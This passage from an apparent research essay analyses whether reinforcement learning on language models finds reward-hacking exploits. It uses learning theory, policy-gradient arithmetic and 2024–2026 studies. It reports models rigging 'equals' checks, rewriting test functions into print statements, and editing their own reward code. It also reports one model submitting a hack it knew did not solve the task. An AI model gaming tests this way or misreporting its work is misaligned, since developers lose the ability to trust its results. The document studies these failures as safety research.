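| 4 | *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| 6 | product of six inputs | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |

A single intermediate reward can greatly reduce the number of steps. If the target also includes the product of the first three inputs, the leap for the product of six falls from 6 to 3, and the number of steps falls from 10¹⁵ to 10⁶. Simpler rewards helped Lenski's digital organisms in a similar way.

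In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 neurons on a target that used 14 of 100 inputs. The target was the sum of the first input and the products of the first five, the first nine and all 14. The largest step added five new inputs, so the leap was 5. The error fell as the network learned each new group, with a long plateau before each fall.

The conjecture goes well beyond what the two papers proved. The 2022 paper established the leap-1 case for inputs of +1 and −1, in wide two-layer networks with suitable settings. A leap of 1 is necessary for learning with a number of examples proportional to *d*, and it is nearly always sufficient, except for some unusually symmetrical targets. For larger leaps, the 2023 paper's proof that SGD succeeds in about the predicted number of steps covers only certain products, with normally distributed inputs. The proof also assumes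 that the two layers are trained one after the other and that the size of the weights is limited. A separate theorem gives a lower limit of about *d* to the power of the leap for inputs of +1 and −1, but it applies to algorithms that use noisy averages, whereas SGD uses individual examples.

Nobody has calculated the leap of a real coding exploit. The leap is measured by counting unknown inputs in an artificial task, and it isn't clear what would correspond to those inputs in a language model that already represents functions, tests and error messages. We can be more confident that learning time depends much more on the largest step that brings no benefit until it is complete than on the total number of parts.

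### What evolution could learn

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist, asked which functions natural selection could find in a realistic time with a realistic population. In the model of Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, an ideal function gives the best response to every combination of circumstances, and each organism has a function of its own. Both give responses of +1 or −1. An organism's performance is the average of

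> ideal response × organism's response

Performance is 1 if the organism always responds correctly, and 0 if it is right half the time, as it would be by guessing. In each generation, selection compares a limited number of mutants using only their performance on a limited number of experiences. Valiant calls a family of functions evolvable if evolution can get close to any of them, from any starting point, with resources that don't grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

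Suppose the ideal response is +1 only when both *x*₁ and *x*₄ are +1, and all combinations of inputs are equally likely. An organism that responds only to *x*₂ has a performance of 0, and one that responds only to *x*₁ has a performance of 0.5. A mutation that adds *x*₄ to the second organism raises its performance to 1. Valiant proved that evolution can find any function of this kind, where every input in a chosen set must be +1. Parity functions are different, because every wrong choice of inputs has a performance of 0. Evolving an arbitrary parity function requires either a population or a number of generations that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

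In 2008 Vitaly Feldman connected evolvability to a form of machine learning in which the learner never sees individual examples. In each query, the learner chooses a function of the input and receives an estimate of how strongly it correlates with the correct answer. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states Feldman's result that evolution can find a family of functions if and only if the family can be learned efficiently through such queries. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains that the harder part is showing that evolution can find every such family, which Feldman did by constructing an evolutionary algorithm that simulates the queries.

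Gradient descent on the squared error is also close to this form of learning because, as in the parity calculation, the correct answers affect the average slope only through a correlation. This is why parity is hard for evolution, for gradient descent on large batches and in the leap theory.

*Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) shows that, in this theory, evolution can learn the same families of functions even if it must avoid deep fitness valleys, so that performance never falls much below its starting level. But the proof lets us choose how organisms represent their functions and which mutations they have. A real network's architecture is given, and its landscape may not contain a route that avoids deep valleys.

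Valiant suggested that evolution as a whole proceeds in stages. In each stage, the environment and the results of earlier stages happen to make a new target reachable, and populations then evolve toward it. Training on a sequence of tasks could similarly split a difficult exploit into several easy stages.

### Getting more out of the data

The leap theory assumes that SGD uses every example once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) found that using each batch twice lets gradient descent learn many targets faster than the theory allows for single use. The first update changes the network by an amount that depends on the correct answer. When the same example is used again, the slope also depends on that answer, so the two effects can combine into something like the answer's square.

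Squaring the answer can reveal a relationship that the answer itself does not. Suppose the correct answer is *y* = *x*³ − 3*x*, where *x* has a standard normal distribution. Then *y* is uncorrelated with both *x* and *x*², but *y*² is positively correlated with *x*². *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines a new version of the leap for learners that can transform the answer in this way. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) argues that the step size also affects which kinds of information SGD can extract, so the target alone doesn't determine the leap.

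This route is less useful when an answer is only right or wrong. If *y* is always +1 or −1, *y*² is always 1, so squaring the answer doesn't help with parity. A pass-or-fail reward has the same limitation. Reusing examples may still reduce the number of different ones that training needs. Barak and colleagues' networks learned sparse parities from small datasets after many passes, often by grokking.

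Gradient descent can also get past a leap when inputs are correlated or unevenly distributed. Suppose each input is +1 three quarters of the time, and the target is still *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. The correct answer times *x*₁ now averages 0.25, compared with 0.0625 for an irrelevant input, so each relevant input stands out on its own even though the function hasn't changed.

In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) studied a more natural case. A network had to distinguish random noise from data with two hidden patterns. The first was visible in relationships between pairs of inputs, and the second only in relationships among more than two. When the patterns varied independently, a single neuron needed more than about *d*³ examples to find the second, where *d* is the number of inputs. When the patterns tended to occur together, about *d* × (log *d*)² examples were enough to find both.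 For 1,000 inputs, that reduces the requirement from about a billion examples to about 48,000, ignoring constant factors.

When the patterns are correlated, the easier one creates a slope towards the difficult one. Without the correlation, the slope towards the difficult pattern is proportional to the cube of the neuron's alignment with it, which starts at only about 0.03. The correlation adds a term proportional to the neuron's alignment with the easier pattern, which grows quickly. In a larger network, the long plateaus disappeared and the loss fell smoothly, much as it does on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Bardone and Goldt suggest that independent patterns are a poor model of real data. Similarly, there might be a slope towards part of an exploit that earns no reward itself, if that part were useful in the same situations as something that training already rewarded.

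These results make it risky to treat the theoretical limits as predictions about actual training. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) point out that no general theorem shows that limits proved for algorithms that use averages also hold for ordinary SGD. They give a problem for which the usual method predicts that the number of examples must grow as a power of *d*, but SGD needs only about log *d*.

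### A network built to learn

A computer can solve ordinary parity efficiently by looking at examples individually. Suppose there are three bits, any of which may be in the secret. If 100 gives "even", the first bit is not in the secret. If 110 gives "odd", the second bit must be. If 011 then gives "even", the third bit must be too. Each example is an equation, and with *d* bits, a computer can solve for the secret using a few more than *d* random examples.

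Abbe and Sandon proved in *On the universality of deep learning* (2020) that SGD can do this too if it starts from the right network. More generally, they proved that from such a start, SGD can efficiently learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The designer can build the starting network, which is of moderate size, without knowing the target function. The network works like a computer running a learning algorithm, and the weight changes after each example serve as its memory. It still works when the updates contain small errors.

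The construction needs gradients from individual examples. Abbe and Sandon also proved that SGD loses this ability when it averages each gradient over a large enough batch of fresh examples, because averaging hides the equation each example provides. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), the longer version of this work, they note that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had not proved that SGD can't learn parity, since a suitable algorithm can recover the secret from gradients on individual inputs.

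Barzilai and Shamir call the architecture "extremely unnatural", and nobody would expect it to arise from random weights. So the theorem is little evidence of how likely normal training is to find an exploit. But it disproves the general claim that gradient descent can never learn a target with no partial payoff. Anyone making such a claim has to specify the starting weights, the architecture and how training uses its data. Random weights are a reasonable assumption for a new network, but RL on a language model starts from weights that pretraining has shaped.

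### Exploits protected by cryptography

Some targets are probably out of reach for every starting network, because no efficient algorithm can learn them. Parity with a few wrong answers may be one of them. A wrong answer gives a false equation, which can spoil the whole solution. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the chance that 1,000 examples are all correct is about one in 2 × 10²². The computer scientist Michael Alekhnovich conjectured in 2003 that parity with noise is inherently hard. Barak and colleagues note that several cryptographic schemes depend on this problem being hard, even when the secret involves only a few positions.

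An even clearer example is a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn each input into an output. Anyone with the key can calculate the output quickly, but without it, no efficient method can distinguish the outputs from random ones. Abbe and Sandon note that a network of moderate size can represent any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, so some setting of the weights contains the key and gives every output correctly. But a training method that found those weights from examples, or predicted new outputs noticeably better than chance, would break the function. If the function is secure, gradient descent must fail, and so must evolution and human codebreakers. Cryptographers have not proved that such functions exist, but much of modern security relies on the assumption that they do.

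Suppose a scoring program gives full marks to any submission that includes a certain 128-bit key. A model that always included the key would get a perfect score, and its weights could easily store 128 bits. But a key with 127 correct bits earns nothing, so training has no slope to follow toward the right one. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, which is too many for training to find the right one by guessing.

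This protection applies only to finding the key from the rewards. If the model can read the key in a file, or the program that checks the key has a bug, the model can get full reward without solving the cryptographic problem.

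## What changes when an exploit must first be sampled?

In RL, one correct guess can be enough for a model to start learning an exploit. No model will guess a 128-bit key, but many exploits are far easier to guess. Whether training finds an all-or-nothing exploit therefore depends mostly on how often the model already produces it by chance.

### The policy gradient

Most RL on language models uses some version of the policy gradient. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the general formula. When each rollout gets a single score at the end, it becomes

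> gradient of average reward = average over rollouts of
> (reward − average reward) × gradient of log(probability of the rollout)

The term in the first brackets is the rollout's advantage, which is positive if the rollout scored above average. The other factor is the direction to move the weights to make that rollout more likely. Training therefore makes rollouts that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log probability of a rollout is a sum with one term per token. The update adjusts the probability of every token in the rollout, whether or not it helped earn the reward.

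The reward appears only as a multiplier, and the formula has no term for how the reward would change if the rollout were slightly different. Training can therefore reinforce a complete exploit even when half of it would have earned nothing.

The gradient of log *p* is the gradient of *p* divided by *p*, so a behaviour that appears in one rollout out of a thousand counts a thousand times as much when it does appear. On average, this extra weight cancels out the behaviour's rarity. If the reward is always 0 or 1, the average update is the gradient of the probability of success, as a proof in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows.

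Suppose a model uses an exploit with probability *p* and earns 1, and otherwise earns 0. The network sets *p* through a number *z*, called a logit, where *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). In a rollout with the exploit, the advantage is 1 − *p*, and the slope of log *p* with respect to *z* is also 1 − *p*. In any other rollout, the advantage is −*p* and the slope of log(1 − *p*) is −*p*. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives

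> average push on the logit = *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The push is 0.25 when *p* is one half, about 0.01 when *p* is 1 in 100, and about one millionth when *p* is 1 in a million. It also approaches 0 as *p* approaches 1. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) notes that developers routinely discard tasks that a model always or never solves, because they provide no useful gradient.

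These pushes arrive very unevenly. When *p* is 1 in a million, nearly all of the average push comes from one rollout in a million, which pushes the logit by almost 1. Each of the others pushes it by about a trillionth. Unlike on the plateaus of the previous section, where every training step had a faint slope, training here gets almost nothing for a very long time and then one strong push.

### One success among sixteen

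The method that compares several rollouts for the same problem usually also divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's rewards vary:

> advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, there is no update. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "exploration inefficiency problem" for the case where every rollout fails. If one of the 16 succeeds, the average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, or about 0.24. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful rollout an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and each failure an advantage of about −0.26. If eight had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of only 1.

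This helps only in groups that contain a success. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, drew a group of 16 rollouts for each of 48 problems at every training step, or 768 rollouts in all. If each rollout had a 1 in a million chance of finding an exploit, about 16 groups in a million would contain a success. At 768 rollouts per step, it would take about 1,300 steps to draw a million rollouts, which would contain one success on average.

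That estimate assumes the exploit works on any of the problems. If it works on only one, which gets 16 rollouts each time it comes up, that problem has to come up about 62,500 times. RL is therefore much more likely to find a flaw in the software that scores every task than a flaw in a single task, even if a rollout on an affected task is equally likely to exploit either one.

### Three steps at one in a hundred

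Suppose an exploit takes three steps, and the model takes each with a probability of 1 in 100, independently of the others. If only the complete exploit is rewarded, a rollout has a 1 in a million chance of earning the reward, so the first success takes a million rollouts on average. If each step earns its own reward, the model can learn the steps one at a time, each after about 100 rollouts, for a total of about 300.

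| Chance of each step | Rollouts if only the whole exploit pays | Rollouts if each step pays and the model learns them in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 2 | 8 | 6 |

These figures assume that the model learns a step completely from one success. Real updates change probabilities less. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit that stops an update from pushing a token's probability up further once it has risen by 40%. If every success raised the probability of each step it contained by 40%, learning the steps in turn would take about 1,000 rollouts. When only the whole exploit is rewarded, one success makes the next 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as likely. The second success then takes about 364,000 more rollouts and the third about 133,000. The total comes to about 1.6 million rollouts, most of them before the first success.

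The lower rows of the table show another way to reach the exploit. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses "Multiplicative Barrier" for the tiny chance of completing a whole chain of steps when the model can manage each step on its own. It argues that RL on problems a model can already solve makes the individual steps more reliable, which brings long chains within reach. If training on honest tasks raised the chance of each of the exploit's three steps from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the complete exploit would become a thousand times more likely, even though training had never rewarded it.

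### One rollout in place of many weight changes

The original argument counts changes to the weights. But an exploit may be a long sequence of actions that the current weights already produce occasionally, so training only has to make the model choose it more often. When a rollout happens to contain the whole sequence, the policy gradient gives a direction for changing all the weights together to make that sequence more likely.

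The code for the rigged "equals", for example, may run to a hundred tokens, but most of them are nearly certain once the model has started to write such an object. The exploit is rare because a few decisions are unlikely. The model can already define an object, so training only has to make those decisions more likely. If there are three, each with a probability of 1 in 100, training has to raise each to about 79% for the model to use the exploit half the time.

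RL seems to work largely through a few decisions, at least in mathematics. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) combined a base model (the model before RL) with the same model after RL. Where the two preferred different tokens, at about 4% of positions, the combination used the RL model's choice. Everywhere else it sampled from the base model. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from RL. The result fits the idea that RL redirects a model that can already do most of the reasoning, but it doesn't show how many weights had to change to alter those few choices.

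An exploit that a model could sample may still be too improbable to ever appear in training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct answers are so improbable that a limited number of samples will effectively never include them. An exploit that needs 30 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 100 chance, has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. No training run will ever sample it, so the original argument applies almost unchanged. Only weight changes that training makes for other reasons can raise the exploit's probability.

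### Long chains in theory

Agarwal and colleagues proved how small the policy gradient can get. Their example is a chain of positions with a reward only at the far end. At each position the model chooses among four actions, one of which leads towards the reward. If the probability of the right action is below 1/4 everywhere, and the chain is long enough for the theorem to apply, the gradient is no larger than

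> (1/3)^(*H*/4)

where *H* is roughly the number of positions. For a chain of 600, this is less than 10⁻⁷¹. The model is then far from the best strategy, yet the landscape around it looks almost perfectly flat. The curvature and many higher derivatives are just as tiny, so methods that use curvature to leave saddle points don't help either. This is the exact gradient. An estimate from rollouts would almost always be exactly zero.

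Agarwal and colleagues stress that the chain is hard only for methods of this type. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve it in a reasonable number of attempts. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that gradient ascent eventually finds the best strategy if some attempts start at every position, though the proof doesn't limit how long this takes. A coding task could have a similar effect if it started with part of an exploit in place, such as a redefined "equals", because the model would have to find only the remaining steps.

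How much the base model matters is the subject of Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. They measure it with a coverage coefficient:

> coverage coefficient = largest value, over all prompts and responses, of
> probability under the best model / probability under the base model

If the best model would use an exploit half the time and the base model uses it once in a million rollouts, the coefficient is at least 500,000. It is roughly the number of responses that someone would have to draw from the base model before a high reward appeared by chance. Foster and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs at least about this many samples:

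> samples needed ≳ the smaller of the coverage coefficient and *e*^(maximum reward / *β*)

Here *β* is the strength of a penalty that many developers use to keep the trained model close to the base model. With a maximum reward of 1 and a *β* of 0.1, even the best model under the penalty can be at most *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the base model to give a particular response. If the base model used an exploit one time in a million, that model would use it about 2% of the time. But Liu and colleagues used a *β* of 0.0001, which is far too weak to limit an exploit in this way, and they periodically replaced the base model in the penalty with the partly trained model.

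Better exploration can reduce how many responses need a score, but in this theory it can't reduce how many the algorithm must draw. The proof covers a simplified model in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features. Under further assumptions, if the algorithm can return to a partial response and explore from there, the number of draws depends only on how well the base model covers each token, rather than the whole response. For the three-step exploit, that coverage factor would be about 100 instead of a million.

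A low starting probability can also lead RL to strengthen a worse strategy. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs tasks in which a wrong chain of reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. RL settles on the correct chain if the base model chooses it often enough, and otherwise strengthens the wrong one. In the same way, an honest method that works some of the time could keep RL from learning a rare exploit, even if the exploit would always work.

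### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

If RL could only strengthen what a base model already does, it could not find an exploit that the base model never produces. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RL is limited in this way, mostly using mathematics and programming problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after RL, using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@*k* measures reliability when *k* is one, and comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all when *k* is in the hundreds. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

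| RL steps | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved in 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL made the model much more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve shrank. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in several families of models. On one set of 30 competition problems, a base model solved 23, including all 19 that it solved after RL. They read the reasoning on the hardest problems to check that the base models weren't just guessing, and most of the solved problems had at least one sound solution. They concluded that RL, as developers then practised it, stayed within the limits of the base model. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, which doesn't require the student to find the solution first, did extend those limits.

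Even if this conclusion is right, it offers little reassurance about exploits. A base model that solves a problem within 256 attempts may succeed only once in a hundred attempts or less, and RL can make that success routine. Wu and colleagues tested a model on puzzles that involved colouring the points of a network so that linked points had different colours. RL raised its success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, yet with 2,048 attempts per puzzle, the model solved every puzzle both before and after RL. If the behaviour had been an exploit, the developer would have faced the same problem whether RL had created the ability or only made it more reliable.

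Failure in 256 attempts is also weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. A model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail all 256 about 97% of the time, but a long training run could still sample a success.

Researchers at NVIDIA were more optimistic about RL. They argued in *ProRL* (2025) that it can extend a model's abilities if it goes on long enough, especially where the base model is weak. In a companion report, Liu and colleagues describe training a model with 1.5 billion weights on about 136,000 problems in five areas, using some 16,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They kept the rollouts varied by making the model's choices more random. The model's score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8%, partly because it learned to put answers in the required format. On several kinds of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress, which they attributed to missing skills or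 background knowledge.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on that report, tested the resulting models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. After prolonged RL, the later version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed 175 that the base model had solved. An earlier version stayed ahead of the base model on three kinds of puzzle, up to the largest number of attempts.

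Sun and colleagues designed a cleaner test by inventing a programming language that no model could have seen before, based on a computer game about sorting robots in a factory. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and RL with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. They then rewarded the model for the fraction of each puzzle's tests that its program passed. Its performance improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

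This is strong evidence against the claim that RL can never go beyond what the base model can sample in practice. It also supports doubts that RL can find all-or-nothing exploits, because the pass-or-fail reward did not work without the partial payoff. The model may have had some successes to learn from during the long wait before the rise. At a success rate of 0.01%, 450 steps of 768 rollouts would contain about 35 complete solutions.

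### Results from 2026

Most of the newer results favour sharpening. In Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. They interpret the early rise as RL unlocking reasoning patterns that were dormant since pretraining. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, always choosing its most likely token, solved only after RL. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that ordinary RL lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't.

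*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the clearest exception. It trained a model to write precise specifications of what programs should do, first on examples and then with RL. With 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7% of the problems before RL and 96.3% after. It solved 33 problems that it had not solved before RL and failed one that it had. After RL, it also solved more problems with eight attempts than it had with 256 before. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so more attempts might have closed some of it.

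*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that the earlier evidence is observational, because nobody had supplied the knowledge a model lacked and then tested whether RL learned to use it. It also describes research into why RL loses solutions. Rare successes on hard problems are often missing from small groups of rollouts, while training strengthens whatever the model is already likely to produce. For example, a solution with a probability of 1 in 100 appears in a group of 16 only about 15% of the time. A rare exploit could fade in the same way before training had rewarded it often enough to establish it.

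### Skills that the model learns separately

The estimate of 300 rollouts assumed that the model learned each new step with the earlier ones already in place. Different tasks might instead teach the steps separately, and the model would still have to combine them.

RL doesn't always teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often reached above 69% accuracy on each of two mathematical skills after RL, but rarely did well on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. If the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains, RL improved its results on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, RL didn't help, even though the model had all the separate skills.

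Once a model can combine a few skills, it handles longer combinations more easily. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models reused smaller calculations inside larger ones they had not seen in training. They learned calculations that split evenly into two parts before they learned those with one long chain of dependent steps.

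An exploit may therefore be harder to find when each part depends on the one before it than when its parts are separate. But programming constantly requires a model to combine skills, so a coding model is probably more like the models that had already seen two-part chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) advises developers to train models that use software tools on complete multi-step tasks instead of isolated skills. This training will also make the models better at the coordination that an intricate exploit needs.

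## Do exploits that pay off in part get learned step by step?

When part of an exploit earns some reward, RL can learn the exploit step by step, before any rollout contains all of it. A crude version earns a little extra reward, so training makes it more common. The model then produces more variations on it, some of which earn more, and training reinforces those too.

Padding and flattery can be learned step by step. If a scorer gives longer answers slightly higher scores, one extra sentence raises the score a little. Rollouts already vary in length, so training can reinforce the longer ones from the first step.

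Copying expected answers into a program is a less clear case, because whether it earns partial reward depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a model can see ten tests. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, each copied answer can raise it by a tenth, so the model can learn to copy them one at a time, as with the three-step exploit when each step earned its own reward. But if the program has to pass every test, copying nine answers may earn no more reward than copying none.

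### When honest success strengthens an exploit

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted exploits of the easy kind. A language model judged the answers, and a second judge added a bonus if an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a special format. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on each feature with two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one about health. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between steps 68 and 478.

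The start of hacking depended on whether good answers already tended to contain the feature. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

| Tasks | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | 0.57 | 460 |
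| Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

Honest successes can therefore reinforce half of an exploit if that half is more common in successful rollouts than in failed ones. Some mutations in Lenski's digital organisms spread in a similar way. The clearest effect in Wang and colleagues' runs was in the other direction, with features that accompanied poor answers taking longest to spread. But there were only six runs, and the features also differed in other ways.

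Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found what looks like a longer path. They trained a coding model with 14 billion weights on an incomplete set of tests, rewarding it for the fraction its programs passed. The model could cheat by using the rigged "equals" described earlier, making the program exit early, or adding a settings file that the testing software loads. They used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to check whether the programs really worked.

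Correct programs were the most common at first. Programs that passed the weak tests but only some of the complete tests then became more common, and later programs that passed almost none of the complete tests became the most common. Hacking reached a quarter of rollouts at about step 164 and stayed there.

Beigi and colleagues also questioned the model about a fixed set of programs throughout training. By about step 27 it had begun to judge whether a program was correct, by step 47 to predict whether the weak tests would accept it, and by step 103 to explain how a wrong program could pass. This sequence resembles the staircases of learning theory, but the abilities are not parts of the exploit as lines of code are. In one example, the same model writes a rigged "equals" at step 40 and mistakes it for a solution. By step 140 it acknowledges that it hasn't solved the task, but submits the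 program anyway. The complete exploit therefore appeared about sixty steps before the model could regularly explain such exploits.

The abilities probably still helped the exploit spread. When the researchers removed the patterns of internal activity associated with all three, the hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy barely changed.

### Failed hacking, retreat and return

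Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied an exploit with less partial reward. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion), on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. Each training step used 16 rollouts on each of 16 problems.

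Training went through the same phases in both models and with five different random seeds:

- **Failed hacking, up to about step 10.** Many rollouts rewrote the test function from the very first step. But most of the new versions still contained real checks, which the model's own program then failed.
- **Retreat, from about step 10 to step 25.** The models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
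- **Successful hacking, from about step 25.** The models went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with statements that only printed something, so any program that ran would pass.

By the end of training, Phi hacked 99.9% of the test problems when it could edit the tests, and Llama hacked 78.9%. Without that access, Phi solved only 1.2% and Llama 1.9%, while copies trained without the loophole solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

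The exploit requires replacing the test function and making sure the replacement has no real checks. Replacing it with another set of real checks earned nothing extra. A failed rewrite got the same 0.5 for compiling as a failed honest program, and these rewrites earned less on average because honest programs occasionally earned the full 3.5. So this was a small all-or-nothing exploit, and RL found it within about 6,400 rollouts.

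The complete exploit was not hard to find, because the models already often rewrote the tests, which was half of it. Suppose a third of the rollouts in the first ten steps rewrote the tests, and 1 rewrite in 100 happened to contain no real checks. The complete exploit would then have occurred eight or nine times before the retreat. Wu and Tang write that most of the early attempts failed, so a few may have succeeded.

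### Did honest practice improve the exploit?

Wu and Tang suggest that the retreat helped because trying to solve the problems seems to have improved the models' understanding of what would pass, which led to a better hack. If they are right, reward for honest work reinforced the middle steps of a path to an exploit, as in the biologists' cases where a part first served a different function.

Their own experiments better support a simpler explanation. They limited the number of correct programs that could affect each update to values from 50 down to 10. In both models, lower limits shortened the retreat from hacking and made successful hacking begin sooner. If the exploit had depended on learning from honest successes, lower limits should have delayed it. They also tried easier problems, which gave the models more honest successes. Phi then never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved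 fewer of these problems, did.

Wu and Tang conclude that the return depends on how scarce honest reward is. Some practice may still have helped, since ten correct programs passed even at the lowest limit, but selection among rewrites could have changed the strategy without it. Rewrites usually failed if they included real checks and passed if they didn't, so training would favour leaving the checks out even if the model learned nothing new about testing.

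Two measurements would help settle this. The first is the number of harmless rewrites in the first ten steps, since a strategy that was already present didn't have to be invented during the retreat. The second compares a model that practises honestly for 25 steps before the loophole opens with one that has the loophole from its first training step. If practice matters, the first model's rewrites should succeed more often as soon as the loophole is available.

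### From flattery to tampering with the reward

Carson Denison and colleagues built a path of this kind on purpose in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious exploits. The early tasks rewarded flattery, such as agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. In the last task, the model could edit the code that calculated its reward.

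Models that had gone through the earlier tasks edited this code in well under 1% of attempts, even though training had never rewarded them for it. Retraining a model not to exploit the early tasks made it tamper less but did not stop it completely.

Here the partial payoffs came from different tasks, and the model apparently carried over a general tendency to look for such opportunities. A low rate at the last stage is less reassuring in RL than in a finished model. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the behaviour would appear about once every four steps in a training run with 256 rollouts per step, and training could then reward it directly.

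### Sudden rises without a leap

An exploit that suddenly takes over looks as if training had crossed a gap. But the policy gradient produces the same curve when it strengthens a simple behaviour that was present all along. If a model uses an exploit with probability *p*, the average push on its logit is *p*(1 − *p*), and each unit of change in the logit changes *p* by another factor of *p*(1 − *p*). So

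> growth rate of *p* is proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)²

While *p* is small, an exploit that is ten times rarer grows a hundred times more slowly. Starting from 0.1%, the time needed to reach 50% divides up like this:

| Rise in the exploit's frequency | Share of the total time |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 89% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% |
| 10% to 50% | 1% |

(The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.) Someone who checked only whether hacking was above 10% would see nothing for almost the whole run and then a jump. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the early part up to about four times shorter with groups of 16, but doesn't change the general shape.

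Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the company trained a model with a billion weights to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word. Such an exploit has no parts to assemble, so a leap was hardly possible.

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
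| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

In related runs that rewarded the word "silver", its frequency stayed near zero, then rose to about half within roughly 20 steps. Prime Intellect overstates its results when it concludes that no hack is too rare for RL to find. The frequencies for the rarest words are rough, because they match one, two and three occurrences in 640 samples. But even "Tuesday" would turn up about once in every five batches of 128 rollouts, while an exploit with a probability of 1 in a million would probably not have appeared once in the whole run.

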